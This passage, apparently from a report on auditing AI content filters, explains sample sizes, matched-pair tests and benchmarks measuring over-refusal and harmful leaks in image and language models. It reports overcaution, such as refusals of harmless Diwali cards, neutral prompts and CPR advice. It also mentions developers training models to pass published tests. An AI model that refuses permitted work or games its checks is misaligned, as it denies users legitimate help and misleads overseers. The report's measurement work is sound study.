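The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The terms in square brackets measure how much refusals vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so smaller differences take many more requests to detect. Telling a 10 percent refusal rate from a 20 percent rate would take about 200 requests per group, compared with about 3,800 for telling 10 percent from 12.

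Matched pairs usually require fewer requests, because only pairs in which the system refuses one version and not the other are informative. Suppose it refuses only the suspect version in 6 percent of pairs and only the neutral version in 1 percent, again a difference of 5 points. The tester would then need about 220 pairs, or 440 requests, instead of 1,360. This reduction depends on the system treating both versions the same way in most pairs. If its answers to the two versions were unrelated, the tester would need nearly 700 pairs, or nearly 1,400 requests.

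Zhang and colleagues analysed their pairs with McNemar's test. If the style made no difference, a pair that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. If about 15 of the 220 pairs in an audit changed, and in 13 of those the model refused only the suspect version, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.7 percent, so chance would be a poor explanation.

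These numbers refer to different requests, because sending the same picnic request 680 times would mostly show how the system treats that request. Repeats are still useful because refusals can be inconsistent. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive storytelling, some harmless creative prompts succeeded on a second attempt, while others succeeded only once the prompt stated that the content was fictional. A tester might send each request three times and average the results.

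The requests should also cover a wide range of subjects, not only picnics. Zhang and colleagues first drew their 100 borderline prompts from the top of a file that turned out to be sorted by topic, so all of them concerned deception or harassment. They then repeated the experiment with 30 prompts from each of ten topics.

An audit may find no statistically significant difference only because it was too small. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compared refusals of image prompts that differed only in the race of the person described. The differences were not significant, and the paper gives the limited sample as the likely reason. Large audits can find bias that isn't there if they test many styles at once. With 20 styles and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm for each, the tester should expect about one false alarm even if the system has no bias.

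Measuring leak rates also takes large samples. OpenAI's report of no failures in its extremism category seems to rest on 39 prompts. A system that failed 7 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of passing all 39. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, a company would need to run about 300 prompts with no failures.

The images are cheap to generate. Yang and colleagues paid $65 to run all their edits on OpenAI's system and $232 on Google's. At those prices, 1,360 images would cost about $15 on OpenAI's system or $53 on Google's, although newer models may cost more. Most of the cost of a good audit is paying people to label the combinations.

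### What existing tests measure

None of the tests described here isolates artistic style or musical genre, and no published audit appears to. Several of the tests are similar enough that such an audit could reuse parts of them.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models follow their developers' published rules. The study generated 20 prompts for each of 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then used language models to judge the answers of 16 models. When each company's own model was the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64 percent of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules, 74 and 79 percent.

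Some of these failures were judging errors. One OpenAI rule required models to give only generic safety advice in an emergency, with a disclaimer, so the judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. A judge that applied the sample clause as literally might fail a history poster because it contains an emblem. The test also used only text, and its prompts were not matched pairs, so it can't show whether style caused a violation.

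In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe images that contained written instructions, some dangerous and some harmless. The ideal response to a dangerous image was to describe it and warn about the danger without repeating the details. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this 12.9 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 refused 70 percent of the dangerous images, while GPT-5 simply described 97 percent of them. The benchmark offers a good way to score partial compliance, but it tests how models read pictures, not how they make them. It varied the size and rotation of the text but not the artistic style.

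Jiang and colleagues' test covers sound as well, which makes it the most relevant to music. It contains 11,024 harmful requests for video with audio. In 1,450 of them, each part is harmless alone but the combination is harmful. The commercial service Seedance 2.0 produced the intended harmful result for 34 percent of all the requests. Because every request is harmful, a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. The test also doesn't include purely musical requests like the wordless march.

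Cheng and colleagues' collection tests image generators for overblocking. It has 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones in nine categories, such as violence and privacy, but no category for style. They kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse, so the refusal rates describe difficult prompts rather than everyday use. According to *InGuard*, most other image safety collections contain only risky prompts, and harmless requests near the boundary are scarce.

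More recent figures suggest that image generators still differ a lot. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of requests, and for 44 percent of those about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3 percent of requests. Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including "Bangladesh's social environment toward women". Many of the study's other prompts concern stereotypes, so the 21.2 percent is not an error rate.

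### Checking a system after release

An audit describes a system on the day of the test. Companies then change their models and filters, and the changes don't always make a system follow its rules more closely. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules less often than the older GPT-4o. Repeating the same audit after each update would reveal such a decline. The company should keep some of the matched pairs secret, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass the published ones.

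Users can report mistakes that an audit misses, if the company lets them appeal. A family whose Diwali card the system refused could press a button, add a sentence of explanation and have a person review the decision. But appeals reveal only errors of excessive caution. Nobody appeals because a model made them a racist poster, and users can't complain about a style change they don't notice. The company therefore also needs to review random samples of both refused and fulfilled requests, while protecting users' privacy.

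The Oversight Board wanted Meta to flag sudden rises in removals of a symbol, and a company could do the same with refusals of requests that involve a symbol or genre. It should track the rate as well as the number. Suppose a system normally refuses 40 of 1,000 weekly requests that mention a swastika. If requests rise to 5,000 before Diwali and refusals rise to 200, the rate is still 4 percent and the filter has probably not changed, although five times as many people have been refused. If refusals rise to 90 of 1,000 in an ordinary week, the increase is far too large to be chance. Someone should then read a sample of the refused requests, because the cause could be a faulty update or a wave of neo-Nazi requests.

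Published error rates are easy to misread unless the company states what it divided by. The hypothetical detector in the discussion of suspect cues wrongly refused 5 percent of harmless requests, but 96.5 percent of its refusals were mistakes. A company could truthfully publish either figure, but it should publish both, along with the leak rate and the number of requests behind each. It should also report results separately for the main symbols and genres. If a filter refused half of all drill verses, an average over all requests would hide the problem, because drill is a tiny share of requests.

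Outsiders can run most of the crossed audit themselves, but they need permission to send the hateful half of the requests, which break most companies' rules and could get a tester's account banned midway. A company that wants independent scrutiny should exempt registered testers from bans, tell them which stage refused each request and keep one version of the system unchanged until they finish. It should also give them access to both the consumer product and the developers' interface, because Cheng and colleagues found very different refusal rates on the two. Testers still wouldn't know how many of the real users who ask for a Third Reich poster mean harm. Only the company has the requests needed to estimate that, so it would have to publish an estimate or let outside researchers examine a sample.
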